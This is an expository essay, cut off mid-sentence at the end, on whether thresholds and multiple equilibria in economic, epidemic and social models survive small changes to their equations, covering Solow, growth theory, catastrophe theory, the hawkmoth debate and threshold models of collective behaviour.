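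A transcritical bifurcation requires two coincidences at the same point. The slope of x′ against x is zero, and changing the parameter m has no effect on x′, because m multiplies x and x is zero. A pitchfork bifurcation also requires zero curvature. Textbooks often list both, along with the saddle-node bifurcation, as having codimension one, but for these two they first restrict attention to equations in which, respectively, zero is always an equilibrium or the two sides of zero are exactly symmetric. These restrictions guarantee every condition except zero slope.

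On a plot with m on the horizontal axis and n on the vertical axis, the folds of x′ = mx − x² + n lie on the curve n = −m²/4, a downward-opening parabola with its peak at the origin. Sweeping m while n stays fixed traces a horizontal line. If n is positive, the line passes above the parabola and meets no fold. If n is negative, it crosses the parabola twice. The line touches the peak only when n = 0, and the bifurcation there is transcritical. The threshold at K = 1 in Park and colleagues' equations is also transcritical, so it too may depend on terms that they left out.

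### Harrod's knife-edge and Solow's reply

Solow introduced his rule about crucial assumptions to criticize a theory of economic growth that he attributed to Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar. In his version of the theory, each unit of output requires fixed amounts of capital and labour, so neither can replace the other. Suppose output worth 100 a year requires capital worth 400, and people save 12% of their income. Saving then adds 3% a year to the capital stock, which Harrod called the warranted rate of growth. The natural rate is the growth rate of the labour force, if technology stands still.

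If capital and the labour force both grow by 3% a year, they stay in balance. If the labour force grows by 4%, jobs grow more slowly than it does, and after 20 years 18% of workers have no job. At 3.1%, unemployment reaches only 2% after 20 years, but it keeps rising and approaches 100% in the very long run. If the labour force grows by 2%, there are too few workers for the machines, and eventually a third of the capital stands idle (own calculations from Solow's formulas). Solow notes that if the two growth rates are equal but the economy begins with unemployment, the unemployment rate stays at its initial level, just as cycles in the predator-prey model keep their initial size.

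He then dropped the assumption of fixed proportions and kept the rest of the theory as he understood it. With the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula in which firms can always replace some labour with capital or some capital with labour, the ratio of capital to yearly output settles at the saving rate divided by the growth rate of the labour force. In the example, the ratio becomes 3 if the labour force grows by 4%, 4 if it grows by 3%, and 6 if it grows by 2%. Wages adjust so that everyone has work. The warranted growth rate adjusts to the natural rate, so the two become equal without any luck.

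Solow also considers an economy in which firms can vary the proportions of capital and labour only within limits. If the ratio of capital to output can range from 3.8 to 4.2, balanced growth is possible for any labour force growth rate between about 2.9% and 3.2% (own calculation), rather than for only one rate. Wider limits widen this range.

The same article contains a threshold that does survive small changes. Solow draws a production curve with a bend in it, so that saving per worker is exactly enough to equip new workers at three levels of capital per worker. The highest and lowest levels are stable, and the middle one is the threshold between them. Two countries with the same saving rate and labour-force growth could end up one rich and one poor if they started on opposite sides of it. Because the curves cross at an angle at all three points, redrawing them slightly moves the crossings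 without removing any.

Historians of economics dispute whether Solow's target was Harrod's actual theory. Halsmayer and Hoover (2013), in *Solow's Harrod*, compare Solow's article with Harrod's 1939 essay, *An Essay in Dynamic Theory*, and find no assumption of fixed proportions in the *Essay*. Harrod expected the amount of capital per unit of output to vary with technology, the business cycle and perhaps the interest rate. He first mentions the natural rate 17 pages into the 30-page essay, after finishing his main analysis. His subject was the gap between the warranted rate and the rate at which output actually grows. If output grows faster than the warranted rate, firms run down their stocks and order more, which makes output grow even faster.

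Halsmayer and Hoover use a fall in saving to show how much Solow's fixed-proportions version differs from Harrod's. In Solow's version, a balanced economy that begins to save less runs short of capital, and unemployment grows. In Harrod's, people who save less spend more, firms run out of stock, and output rises. They add that Harrod's instability can occur even with flexible proportions, because it arises when firms' investment differs from what they planned, which Solow assumed never happens.

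Part of the confusion comes from the word "knife-edge", which can mean an unstable equilibrium or a fragile result. A ball on a hilltop rolls away at a touch, but the hill still has a top if its shape changes slightly. If Halsmayer and Hoover are right, Harrod described an unstable growth path, and a small change to his theory would not obviously make that path stable. Solow's rule is sound either way, although he may have applied it to a theory that Harrod did not hold.

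The rule also applies to Solow's own remedy. Halsmayer and Hoover point out that an economy with flexible proportions can still decline towards zero capital per worker if the labour force grows fast enough. The Cobb-Douglas formula excludes this only because it makes the return to extra capital rise without limit as capital becomes scarce. If a unit of capital can never yield more than 0.3 units of output a year and the saving rate is 12%, capital per worker dwindles whenever the labour force grows by more than 3.6% a year (own calculation). Solow claimed only that there "may not be" a knife-edge, and that there never is one in the Cobb-Douglas case.

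### Growth that neither slows nor explodes

Economists met the problem again when they tried to explain growth by the discovery of new ideas. Let A be the stock of ideas and c a constant that depends on the number of researchers:

A′ = cA^p

The exponent p describes how much existing ideas help people to find new ones. If p is exactly 1, the stock grows by the same percentage every year, forever. Otherwise the growth rate drifts. Starting from A = 1 and growth of 2% a year, the results are as follows (own calculations):

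| p | Growth rate after 125 years | A after 125 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.8% | 10.5 | Growth has halved to 1% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 12.2 | Growth is still 2% |
| 1.05 | 2.3% | 14.4 | A becomes infinite |

In *Growth and Ideas*, Jones discusses this "linearity critique", which economists first raised in the 1960s. He observes that the United States has grown at a steady exponential rate for about 125 years, and that a model should be able to reproduce this. The table suggests that 125 years of data could hardly distinguish the three exponents, especially if the economy also has booms and slumps. The choice of exponent hardly affects a forecast over a few decades, but over 1,000 years it determines whether the model predicts a slowdown, steady growth or something impossible. Conclusions about the distant future that rely on p = 1 therefore need a separate reason to believe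 that value.

Jones's main point is that the critique applies to every model of sustained exponential growth. Older models hide the knife-edge by assuming that technology grows at a constant rate, which is the same equation with p = 1 and no explanation. He asks what could justify an exponent of 1 in each type of model. If growth comes from machines, p is roughly the share of income that goes to capital, about a third. If it comes from education, p = 1 would mean that ten hours of study a week add twice as much skill for someone who already has twice as much. If it comes from ideas, p could even be negative, if the easy discoveries come first. He finds a proportional law most plausible for population, since twice as many people have about twice as many children. An earlier paper, *Population and Ideas* (Jones 1998), calls linearity a crucial assumption in Solow's sense.

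Some models need two such coincidences. In the late 1990s, several economists wanted a theory in which a subsidy to research raises growth permanently but a larger population does not. They let the number of different products grow with the population L, in proportion to L^β, so that each product gets its own share of the researchers. The growth rate of ideas is then proportional to L^(1−β), and population drops out only if β is exactly 1. Each doubling of the population raises the growth rate of ideas by about 7% if β is 0.9 and lowers it by about 7% if β is 1.1 (own calculations from Jones's equation). In the second case, a growing population gradually wears away the effect of any subsidy. The theory also requires p = 1, and Jones calls the result very fragile.

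Abandoning exponential growth does not solve the problem either. In *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities*, Growiec (2010) proves that assuming any regular path for an economy, such as an S-shaped logistic curve, requires at least one knife-edge condition. He also shows that an infinitesimal change to some parameter always eventually ruins the model's long-run predictions. If that is right, requiring results to survive every small change rules out all exact statements about the infinite future. It is more sensible to require that they survive over a stated time span, as with the biologist who needs only the next two peaks.

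Economists disagree about how much to give up. Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003) argue that the theory of growth through innovation is more general than its knife-edge critics suggest. Groth, Koch and Steger (2006), in *Rethinking the Concept of Long-Run Economic Growth*, prefer to widen the definition of regular growth to include non-exponential paths, which allows a wider range of parameter values. Such a definition would include the path for p = 0.95, on which growth slows forever but never stops. The most recent of these papers, Horii's *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (2023), starts from the puzzle that income per person has grown at a remarkably stable rate for decades in most developed countries, yet studies of firms and people have not confirmed the exact spillovers that the usual explanation requires.

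### When robustness became a theory of society

In the 1960s and 1970s, some mathematicians went further and used structural stability to infer what sudden changes in nature and society must look like. Pugh and Peixoto describe René Thom's work as a theory of how forms evolve, in which catastrophes interrupt structural stability. Christopher Zeeman of the University of Warwick named it catastrophe theory and promoted its use in the social sciences.

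The mathematics concerns systems that move downhill on a smooth landscape, like the ball in the valley, while a few outside factors slowly change the landscape's shape. Thom found that with at most four such factors, sudden jumps that survive small changes come in only seven basic types. With two factors there are only two types, the fold and the cusp. The cusp is the unfolded pitchfork, x′ = mx − x³ + h, with both m and h free to vary. It responds smoothly for some values of m and h, and has two stable states, jumps and hysteresis for others.

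Zeeman saw this as a shortcut for fields without established equations. If behaviour sometimes jumps and two factors influence it, a cusp is the natural guess. He and Carlos Isnard applied it to war. The two factors were the threat a nation faces and the cost of fighting, and the nation's policy could jump from restraint to attack. Assuming a cusp implies that the nation will keep fighting under conditions in which it would not have started.

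Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann attacked such applications in *Nature* in 1977. In *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences*, Sussmann and Zahler (1978) took the war model as their main example. They argued that the catastrophes in such models are supposed to explain how people behave, but only restate that discontinuities exist. The objection is strong because Thom's classification assumes a landscape. The predator-prey model has none, because its populations cycle and nothing can roll downhill in a circle. The classification also can't be used to determine which two factors matter or how to measure them, and a modeller who is free to choose both can fit a cusp to almost any jump.

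The theory's defenders included the physicist Michael Berry, who published *In support of catastrophe theory* (1977) in the same journal. His own field offers perhaps the best evidence for it. Sunlight passing through rippling water forms bright lines on the bottom of a pool, and the folds and cusps in those lines have the shapes in Thom's list. The laws of optics supply the function that serves as the landscape, and anyone can compare the predicted pattern with the real one. Isnard and Zeeman had no established law of public opinion to start from, but a social scientist could defend a cusp in the same way by deriving it from assumptions about what people want and know, then testing those assumptions separately.

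Zeeman reversed the reasoning behind the case for robustness. A threshold that disappears when someone adds a small term to the equations deserves distrust, but Zeeman believed in a threshold because it belongs to a type that would not disappear. Small changes to the cubic x′ = r + x − x³ leave both of its folds in place, but that is no evidence that any particular society follows the cubic or an equation close to it. A society whose habits change gradually and reversibly has no fold, and a model that wrongly gives it one can still pass every test for structural stability.

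## The case for equations that are special for a reason

A model can also fail a test for structural stability and still be right about society. Vilela Mendes (2016), in *The Stability of Physical Theories Principle*, gives the usual argument for robustness, which is that models only approximate the natural world, so only their robust properties are likely to show up in it. This argument assumes that every nearby equation could describe the world. But some nearby equations describe things that cannot happen, such as children without parents or an outbreak of measles that nobody brought in. If an equation has its special form because of a fact like this, changing the form makes the model worse. Defenders of special equations therefore want modellers to test only perturbations that could actually occur.

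### Facts behind a special form

A pendulum in a vacuum has the same weakness as the predator-prey model, because the slightest friction would make its endless swings fade. But the swings are endless for a known physical reason, since the pendulum loses no energy without friction. A longer rod slows the swings but doesn't end them. Only friction does, and an engineer can measure it. The predator-prey equations also keep a quantity constant, x + y − ln x − ln y (own calculation), but no law of biology keeps it constant for real foxes and rabbits. It is therefore fair to add competition for food to the model, and the cycles then no longer continue forever.

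In social models, a conservation law may just be correct counting. If everyone either uses AI or does not, the two shares add up to 1. A modeller who adds a small term to the equation for users has to subtract it from the equation for non-users, or the shares will no longer add up to 1.

Symmetry can also be a fact about the system being modelled. Suppose two names for a new gadget are equally short and easy to say. If everybody swapped the names, nothing else would change, so the equations must stay the same after the swap. Someone who adds a term favouring one name has to explain why that name has an advantage.

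An equation may also be special because it describes a state that a system can't leave without outside influence. In a closed population, people catch measles only from others who have it, so a population with no cases stays that way. This is why the best-known threshold in the study of epidemics is not a knife-edge artifact.

### The epidemic threshold with imported cases

Let I be the infected share of a population, b the rate at which infected people infect others, and c the rate at which they recover. People who recover can catch the disease again, as with a cold:

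I′ = bI(1 − I) − cI

This is the simple contagion model of AI use again, with a disease in place of the habit. While cases are rare, each one causes b/c others, and the disease persists only if b/c is above 1, at an infected share of 1 − c/b. The switch at b = c is a transcritical bifurcation, which a small constant term would remove. (The numbers in this part are own calculations.)

Many realistic changes add no such constant. If doctors isolate some patients, which subtracts 0.1I, the threshold moves from b = c to b = c + 0.1. If people become more careful as cases rise, which might subtract 0.5I², fewer people fall ill but the threshold stays at b = c. A negative constant, which turns a gradual decline into a sudden collapse in the general equation, makes no sense here because it would remove infected people even when there are none.

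A positive constant does make sense, since travellers bring the disease in. Suppose that imported cases add 0.001 to the infected share per unit of time. With c = 1, a unit of time is the average length of the illness, and b is the number of people each case infects while cases are rare:

| b | Infected share without imports | With imports of 0.001 | With imports of 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.20% | 0.10% |
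| 0.9 | 0 | 0.92% | 0.48% |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2% | 2.2% |
| 1.1 | 9.1% | 10.0% | 9.6% |
| 2 | 50% | 50.10% | 50.05% |

Strictly speaking, the extra term removes the bifurcation. The infected share now rises smoothly with b, and at b = 1 it is about 3% instead of zero.

A health minister would still be right to use the threshold. Well below it, each imported case starts a chain of infections that ends by itself, after an average of two cases at b = 0.5 and ten at b = 0.9. Halving the number of infected travellers then roughly halves the disease, so border checks are effective. At b = 2, the disease keeps spreading without infected travellers, so halving their number lowers the infected share by only a thousandth of its value, and the minister has to reduce infections at home.

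Imports only blur the threshold. They matter most where b is within about 2√0.001, or 0.06, of 1. If officials can estimate b only to within 0.1, they can hardly tell the blurred threshold from a sharp one. Reducing imports to a hundredth of their level would narrow the blur to about 0.006.

A modeller who has a good reason to keep one feature fixed still has to vary everything else. Suppose that contact tracers isolate half of all cases per unit of time when cases are rare, but can never isolate more than 1% of the population per unit of time. The term −0.01I/(0.02 + I) describes this. It is zero when nobody is infected, so without imports the infection-free state is still an equilibrium for every b, but the gradual threshold becomes a sudden one. The disease can now invade only once b exceeds 1.5, and at that point the infected share jumps from zero to about 31%. It does not return to zero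 until b falls below about 1.2. At b = 1.3, an outbreak that starts below 1.6% of the population dies out, while a larger one grows to about 20%.

### What Peixoto and Smale proved

In 1962 Peixoto extended his result on two-variable systems from the disc to closed surfaces such as the sphere. He showed that the structurally stable systems form an open and dense set, which means that a small enough change to a stable system leaves it stable, and that any system has stable systems arbitrarily close to it.

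Mathematicians hoped that this would also hold with more variables, but Stephen Smale disproved it in 1966, as he recounts in *Differentiable Dynamical Systems* (1967). His counterexample is an open set of four-dimensional systems, none of them structurally stable, as Lam (2021) explains in *Climate modelling and structural stability*. A small enough change to any of these systems therefore gives another unstable one. If a real process lies in this set, every structurally stable model of it is wrong by more than some fixed amount, and insisting on stability would rule out all the most accurate models.

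In their 1983 textbook *Nonlinear Oscillations, Dynamical Systems, and Bifurcations of Vector Fields*, John Guckenheimer and Philip Holmes criticised the suspicion of structurally unstable models as a "stability dogma". They argued that only the properties that matter for the problem at hand have to survive perturbation. For example, an epidemiologist needs to know whether a disease can sustain itself without travellers, but doesn't need infections to be exactly zero below the threshold.

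Lam points out that Smale's result is also compatible with narrower classes of models in which stability is typical. In one such class, systems always move downhill on a smooth landscape and never leave a bounded region. Structurally stable systems are open and dense in this class for any number of variables. Whether a model counts as fragile therefore depends on which equations the modeller is willing to consider, and the modeller has to choose those using knowledge of the real process.

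### The fish pond and the hawkmoth effect

Philosophers of science have argued for more than a decade about what small errors in equations do to forecasts. The dispute began with climate models, but the main example is a pond. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, let r be the number of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold. A modeller believes that next week's value is

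4r(1 − r).

The true law is nine tenths this and one tenth a slightly different curve. For any r, the two predictions for the following week differ by at most 0.005.

The modeller does not know the exact number of fish either, so Frigg and colleagues started 1,024 simulated ponds from values that fitted the measurement and counted how many ended up in each of 32 equal intervals. After four weeks the model's forecast was still close to the one from the true law. After eight weeks the two forecasts did not overlap. When Frigg and colleagues repeated this from 2,048 starting points, the eight-week forecasts agreed in only about a quarter of cases, and almost half were about as far apart as in the first example.

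Even the four-week forecasts were not good enough to bet on. Frigg and colleagues imagined a casino that took bets on the fish at odds based on the model. The gamblers knew no more than the casino, and each bet on outcomes within a certain range of odds. Of 2,048 such casinos, each starting with £1 million, most went bankrupt after a few rounds and none lasted longer than 40.

This is called the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect, in which a small error in the starting state grows until it ruins a forecast. Forecasters can deal with the butterfly effect by running a model from many starting states and reporting probabilities. This does not help if the equation is wrong, because every run contains the same mistake. Frigg and colleagues conclude that modellers should presume nonlinear models are structurally unstable, and that anyone who wants to make predictions with one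 should first show that it is stable. They cite Smale's result in support, but acknowledge knowing of no rigorous proof that structural instability makes probability forecasts diverge. They also accept that an imperfect model can still explain how something works.

Winsberg and Goodwin presumed that climate science was the target of the argument and objected to its generality in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments* (2016). Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg then examined the mathematics in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017). They argue that a lack of structural stability does not imply large errors, citing the solar system as an example. Newton's equations for the planets include no friction, and the slightest drag would eventually make every orbit decay, so the equations are not structurally stable. Astronomers can still predict eclipses centuries ahead.

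Nabergall and colleagues also object to reading "dense" as "likely". Fractions are dense among the numbers between 0 and 1, meaning that there is a fraction arbitrarily close to any number, but a number picked at random is almost certainly not a fraction. Saying that most models are unstable would require a way to assign probabilities to all possible equations. Frigg and colleagues themselves doubt that this can be done, and they use that doubt to argue against averaging forecasts over all possible models. The same objection applies equally to any claim about what most models are like.

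Nabergall and colleagues also deny that the change to the pond's equation is small. Whether it is small depends on whether slopes are compared as well as values. The values of the two curves differ by at most 0.005, but their slopes differ by up to 0.08 (own calculation), and Andronov and Pontryagin's definition requires both differences to be small.

A more serious problem is that the example doesn't illustrate structural instability, because the two pond equations have the same qualitative behaviour. Stretching the scale for r by a few thousandths here and there turns every path of one into a path of the other (own calculation). The forecasts fail because the pond is chaotic. Small gaps double every week on average, so a gap of 0.005 grows to more than half of the range in about seven weeks. Even with the true law, mismeasuring the fish by 0.005 would do similar damage to a forecast of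 their exact number. The model is structurally unstable, but showing this takes a different change, such as lowering the factor 4 to 3.84, which replaces the chaos with a cycle that repeats every three weeks.

A model can therefore correctly predict the kind of behaviour to expect but be wrong about where the system will be in week eight. Consistent with this, Frigg and colleagues report that the two forecasts look more alike again by weeks 16 and 32, because both have spread out towards the pond's long-run pattern. They warn that other models may not behave like this, and that the climate has no fixed long-run pattern because conditions keep changing.

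Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reply that the criticisms fail. They restate their claim to say that if a model is structurally unstable, errors in its structure limit in principle how well it can provide probabilities for decisions. The 2014 article had claimed this for any nonlinear model with the slightest structural error. The restated claim is easier to defend, but someone still has to find out which models are structurally unstable. Lam notes that rigorous results on this are extremely hard to obtain for climate models.

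Frigg and his co-authors have shown that a small error in an equation can ruin a detailed forecast with no sign of the problem in the model's output. Winsberg and his co-authors make a good case that Smale's theorem cannot show how often this happens. Neither result is a reason to reject a threshold merely because its equation has a special form. Lam observes that, despite their bold claims, both sides agree that structural error is a real worry in some cases and disagree mainly about how many.

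### Naming the mechanism and its tolerance

Nabergall and colleagues end by asking which class of models is compatible with the world, while Frigg and colleagues want an argument before anyone relies on a model's predictions. Both groups could accept that anyone using a special equation should name the mechanism that protects its special feature and then ask whether that protection holds exactly or only approximately.

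The mechanism shows which changes are fair, and the tolerance measures how much a fair change matters, as a number that can be compared with what is at stake. If one of the two names for a gadget has an advantage of 0.01, the earlier equation for two competing conventions implies that the worse name can become established once the pressure to conform exceeds about 0.088. If the advantage is 0.0001, that threshold falls to about 0.004 (own calculation). If random events shift opinion by much more than the advantage does, a model can treat the names as exactly equal.

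A modeler can also identify the right mechanism but overlook a gap in it. Many languages have died out for good because children learn a language from people who speak it. Hebrew had no native speakers for well over a thousand years, but people kept reading, writing and praying in it, and from the late 19th century a small group of enthusiasts began to raise their children in it. A linguist who knew only the general rule would have wrongly called the loss of native speakers permanent.

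## Whether multiple equilibria survive differences, errors and private information

Social models usually have two stable equilibria because people follow one another. Many of these models assume that people are identical, never make mistakes or all have the same information. Real people don't fit these assumptions, so a modeller can reasonably relax any of them. Some equilibria survive this, but others disappear after even a slight departure from an assumption.

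### A riot that depends on one person

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square on the brink of a riot. Each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, then the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the riot stops at one person, because everyone else needs to see at least two people rioting. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds are almost the same.

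To see why one person matters so much, let F(n) be the number of people with a threshold of n or less. If n people are rioting now, F(n) will be rioting a moment later, so the crowd is at an equilibrium when F(n) = n. These are the points where the curve of F meets the diagonal on a graph. In the first crowd, F(n) is n + 1 all the way up, so the curve stays one person above the diagonal. Raising any one person's threshold by 1 closes that gap at one point. If the threshold was 40, for example, the riot stops at 40 people (own calculation). In a very large crowd with evenly spread thresholds, the gap shrinks to nothing and every level of rioting is an equilibrium. The full riot is therefore a knife-edge result, because it depends on the curve staying just above the diagonal all the way up.

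Full riots are rare in randomly formed crowds. Suppose 100 people meet by chance in a city where 1% of people have each threshold from 0 to 99. Granovetter calculated that at most one person riots in about half of such crowds. All 100 riot in fewer than 3% of them (own calculation). He also simulated crowds in which people pay more attention to friends than to strangers. The crowd that had produced a full riot then most often had a single rioter. The crowd with the missing threshold hardly changed, and seldom had more than five to ten rioters.

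### A jump that does not depend on one person

Granovetter then gave the 100 people thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25, and varied the standard deviation. When it is small, hardly anyone has a threshold near zero, so almost nobody riots. As it grows, the number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passes about 12.2.

This jump is a fold. At a standard deviation of 12, F crosses the diagonal at about 4 rioters, which is a stable equilibrium, and again at about 8.6, which is unstable. As the standard deviation increases, the two crossings move closer together, and at 12.22 they meet at 6.2 rioters. Beyond that value, the only equilibrium is close to 100. Small changes to the model move the fold but do not remove it. If one person in every hundred riots no matter what, the fold moves from 12.2 to 11.6. If the average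 threshold is 26 instead of 25, it moves to 12.9 (own calculations, which also confirm Granovetter's figures).

A bell-curve crowd is sensitive only when its standard deviation is near 12.2. At 8 or 16, replacing one person makes almost no difference. Granovetter did not distinguish the bell-curve crowd near 12.2 from the evenly spread crowd. He described both as having highly unstable equilibria, and he found no obvious sociological reason why a slight change should have such a large effect.

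In a small crowd, chance makes the fold hard to locate. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated 100 crowds of 100 people, with thresholds drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. Nearly everyone ended up taking part in about a quarter of the crowds, while participation failed to take off in the rest. Someone who watched only one crowd could therefore learn little about which side of the fold the underlying population was on.

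Real people also do not see the whole crowd. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* (Wiedermann, Smith and colleagues, 2019) simulates 100,000 people in a random network, with ten contacts each on average. Some always act, some never do, and the rest join once more than a certain share of their own contacts are active. Even if that share is the same for everyone, people join at very different levels of overall activity, because some happen to know early activists and others do not. The network thus produces a wide range of thresholds without any assumption that people differ in boldness.

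Wiedermann and colleagues turned this result into a formula for F, looked for equilibria, and found folds again, along with hysteresis. In one set of calculations, the low-activity equilibrium disappears once the people who always act make up roughly 15–22% of the population, provided that at least about half the population is willing to act at all. The fold therefore survives changes to the model's form as well as to its numbers. The evidence for hysteresis is weaker, because people in the simulation join but never leave. Only the formula, which applies to purely random networks, implies a return path.

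Models of conversation can contain a line of equilibria like the one in Granovetter's evenly spread crowd. *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (Wyse and Foxall, 2024) studies people who remember the last few opinions they heard and repeat the most common one. Everyone starts out saying B except a committed minority, who always say A. If people remember only the last opinion they heard, conversations among uncommitted people switch exactly as many to A as to B. Without a committed minority, every split between A and B would therefore be an equilibrium. Even the smallest committed minority eventually converts everybody to A, because nothing offsets the switches it causes.

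The same is true if people remember two opinions and toss a coin when the two differ. But if they remember three, the committed minority has to exceed one ninth of the population, or about 11% (own calculation from the condition for equilibrium). A large enough minority can therefore still overturn a convention when memories are longer, but the finding that any minority can do so is a knife-edge result of very short memories.

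### Choices with a random part

In Granovetter's model each person follows a fixed threshold exactly. Economists often describe choices as partly random instead, and Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions*, worked out when conformity still produces several equilibria. They found that it does so when social influence exceeds a certain strength. A simple version shows where the limit comes from. (The numbers in this part are own calculations unless a source is named.)

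Suppose that people choose between two options, such as two messaging apps, and that a share x of them choose the first. For each person the advantage of the first app over the second is

t(x − 0.5) + h + a personal term.

The number t is the strength of conformity, and h is any advantage that everyone agrees on. The personal term covers tastes, moods and mistakes. Suppose it follows the logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one. The share of people for whom the first app is better is then 1/(1 + exp(−(t(x − 0.5) + h))), and at an equilibrium this has to equal the share who use it:

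x = 1/(1 + exp(−(t(x − 0.5) + h))).

As x goes from 0 to 1, the right-hand side traces an S-shaped curve. If neither app is better (h = 0), the curve always crosses the diagonal at x = 0.5, and it crosses elsewhere only if it is steeper than the diagonal at x = 0.5. The curve's slope at any crossing is t × x(1 − x), which is t/4 at x = 0.5. For t below 4, there is therefore one equilibrium, with the population evenly split. For t above 4, there are three. At t = 6, they are at about 0.07, 0.5 and 0.93, and the middle one is unstable.

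Now let one app become better. A fold occurs where the curve touches the diagonal, which requires tx(1 − x) = 1. For t = 6 this happens at x = 0.211 and x = 0.789, and putting these values back into the equation gives h = 0.415 and h = −0.415. If the first app slowly improves, its share creeps up to 21% and then jumps to 96%. To lose those users again, it has to become worse than its rival by 0.415. The range of h with two stable equilibria depends strongly on t:

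| Strength of conformity t | Stable shares if h = 0 | Two stable equilibria exist while h is within |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | no value of h |
| 4.5 | 22% and 78% | 0.057 of zero |
| 6 | 7% and 93% | 0.415 of zero |
| 8 | 2% and 98% | 1.066 of zero |

The condition depends on the strength of conformity relative to the size of personal differences. The personal term has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so t = 4 means that moving from an app nobody uses to one everybody uses is worth 2.2 standard deviations of personal taste. With a normal distribution instead of the logistic one, the figure would be 2.5. Changing the shape of the distribution therefore changes the exact value of the condition but does not remove it.

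If a model treats people as identical, the personal term is zero, and any conformity, however weak, gives two stable equilibria when the apps are equally good. This bistability disappears once differences between people exceed the benefit of conforming. Claiming bistability in a real population therefore requires estimates of both the differences and the benefit.

The equation above treats lasting tastes and passing errors alike, but their effects differ over time. If the personal terms are tastes, a population at 7% stays there. If people draw a new term whenever they reconsider, a run of chance decisions can carry a finite group past the middle into the other basin. For t = 6 and h = 0, each additional 100 people multiplies the average wait for such a switch by about 100,000, so a club of ten would change its app occasionally, but a town practically never would. Errors therefore make both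 equilibria long-lived rather than permanent, though in a large population the difference would be unnoticeable.

Errors can also remove an equilibrium. Macy and Evtushenko reran their crowds with people who sometimes joined too early or too late, and let rioters go home. The errors amounted to about 3% of decisions on average and mostly affected people whose threshold was close to the current level. They made the larger crowds more predictable. Every crowd of 100 reached full participation within about 25 steps, and crowds of 1,000 did so in about ten. Crowds of ten remained hard to predict.

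Macy and Evtushenko explain that errors carry the riot across gaps in the thresholds. Another explanation is that errors push the spread of thresholds past the fold. They have the same effect as redrawing each person's threshold around its original value at each step, with a standard deviation of about 9. Combined with the existing standard deviation of 12.2, this gives a spread of about 15, well past the fold, so the low equilibrium no longer exists. If the original thresholds had a standard deviation of only 5, the combined spread would be about 10. The low equilibrium would survive, and a riot would start only when several people erred at about the same time. Macy and Evtushenko found such a region, where a few errors sometimes start a riot in a crowd without natural instigators.

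If chance eventually carries a population across a basin boundary, the length of a simulation affects the reported threshold. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, let a committed minority move through a network and measured how large it had to be to win over half the population. A minority that did not move needed to be about 25% of the population, but even slight movement reduced this about tenfold. The measured threshold also fell as they lengthened the runs from 200 to 5,000 steps. In many of their settings the minority always won eventually, so they measured how long it took instead.

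### Cultures that freeze and thaw

Rare errors have an even greater effect in a well-known model of culture. Axelrod (1997) asked why differences between groups persist although people tend to become more like those they deal with. He placed simulated people on a grid and gave each a list of cultural features, such as language, religion and style of dress. Each feature has one of several values, called traits. Two neighbours meet at random, and the chance that they interact equals the share of features on which they agree. If they interact, one copies a trait from the other.

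The model reaches an absorbing state once all neighbours agree either on everything, which leaves them nothing to copy, or on nothing, which stops them from interacting. The grid often freezes into regions with different cultures, each uniform. Axelrod's main finding was that local agreement produces this lasting diversity. He suggested that the most interesting extension would be to let traits occasionally change by themselves, as happens when people copy imperfectly.

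Klemm, Eguíluz and colleagues (2003), in *Global culture*, let a grid freeze, changed one randomly chosen trait of one person, waited until the grid froze again, and repeated this. In the end a single culture covered the grid. The rules suggest why. Two neighbours with ten features and nothing in common never interact, but if a random change gives them one trait in common, they interact in a tenth of their meetings and can go on to share everything, so the border between them is no longer permanent. A random change inside a uniform region usually fades, because the surrounding people still agree with each other.

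Klemm and colleagues found that, without errors, one culture dominates a grid of 2,500 people with ten features if each feature has fewer than about 50 possible traits, and that the grid fragments if there are more. This threshold is a knife-edge result because it disappears at any error rate above zero, and the number of traits then hardly matters unless it is very small.

Whether diversity survives errors depends on how often they occur and how large the population is. After an error, a uniform population of N people needs about N ln N steps to become uniform again, where a step is one meeting between two neighbours. That is about 20,000 steps for 2,500 people and about 14 million for a million people (own calculations). If errors are rarer than this, the population usually recovers before the next one and spends most of its time in a single culture, though not always the same one. If they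 are more frequent, new differences accumulate faster than copying can remove them. With one error every million steps, 2,500 people would usually share a culture, while a million people would stay diverse.

Axelrod's conclusion therefore holds in large populations, but for a different reason. The cultures keep changing, and errors sustain their diversity instead of destroying it. Axelrod had explained lasting borders by the rule that similar people interact more. When Klemm and colleagues removed that rule, the size of the largest culture still depended on errors and population size in the same way.

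Later models restored cultural borders by changing how people influence each other. In Axelrod's model, a person copies one neighbour at a time, so one odd neighbour can open a gap in a border. In *Local Convergence and Global Diversity*, Flache and Macy (2008) let people respond to several neighbours together, so one person's error has little influence. Macy and Evtushenko report that this change makes the borders robust to errors, as does letting people choose whom they deal with. Whether frozen diversity is an artifact thus depends on whether people take their habits from individuals or from groups, which researchers could investigate.

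### Private information and a single switching point

In all these models people react to what others have already done. But investors, bank depositors and firms choosing a technical standard often have to act on a guess about what others will do. Economists long held that such situations have several equilibria and that expectations alone determine which one occurs. Global games, models in which each player sees the payoffs with a small private error, cast doubt on this.

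Suppose that many people can invest in a project of quality q. Investing pays

q − 1 + the share of people who invest,

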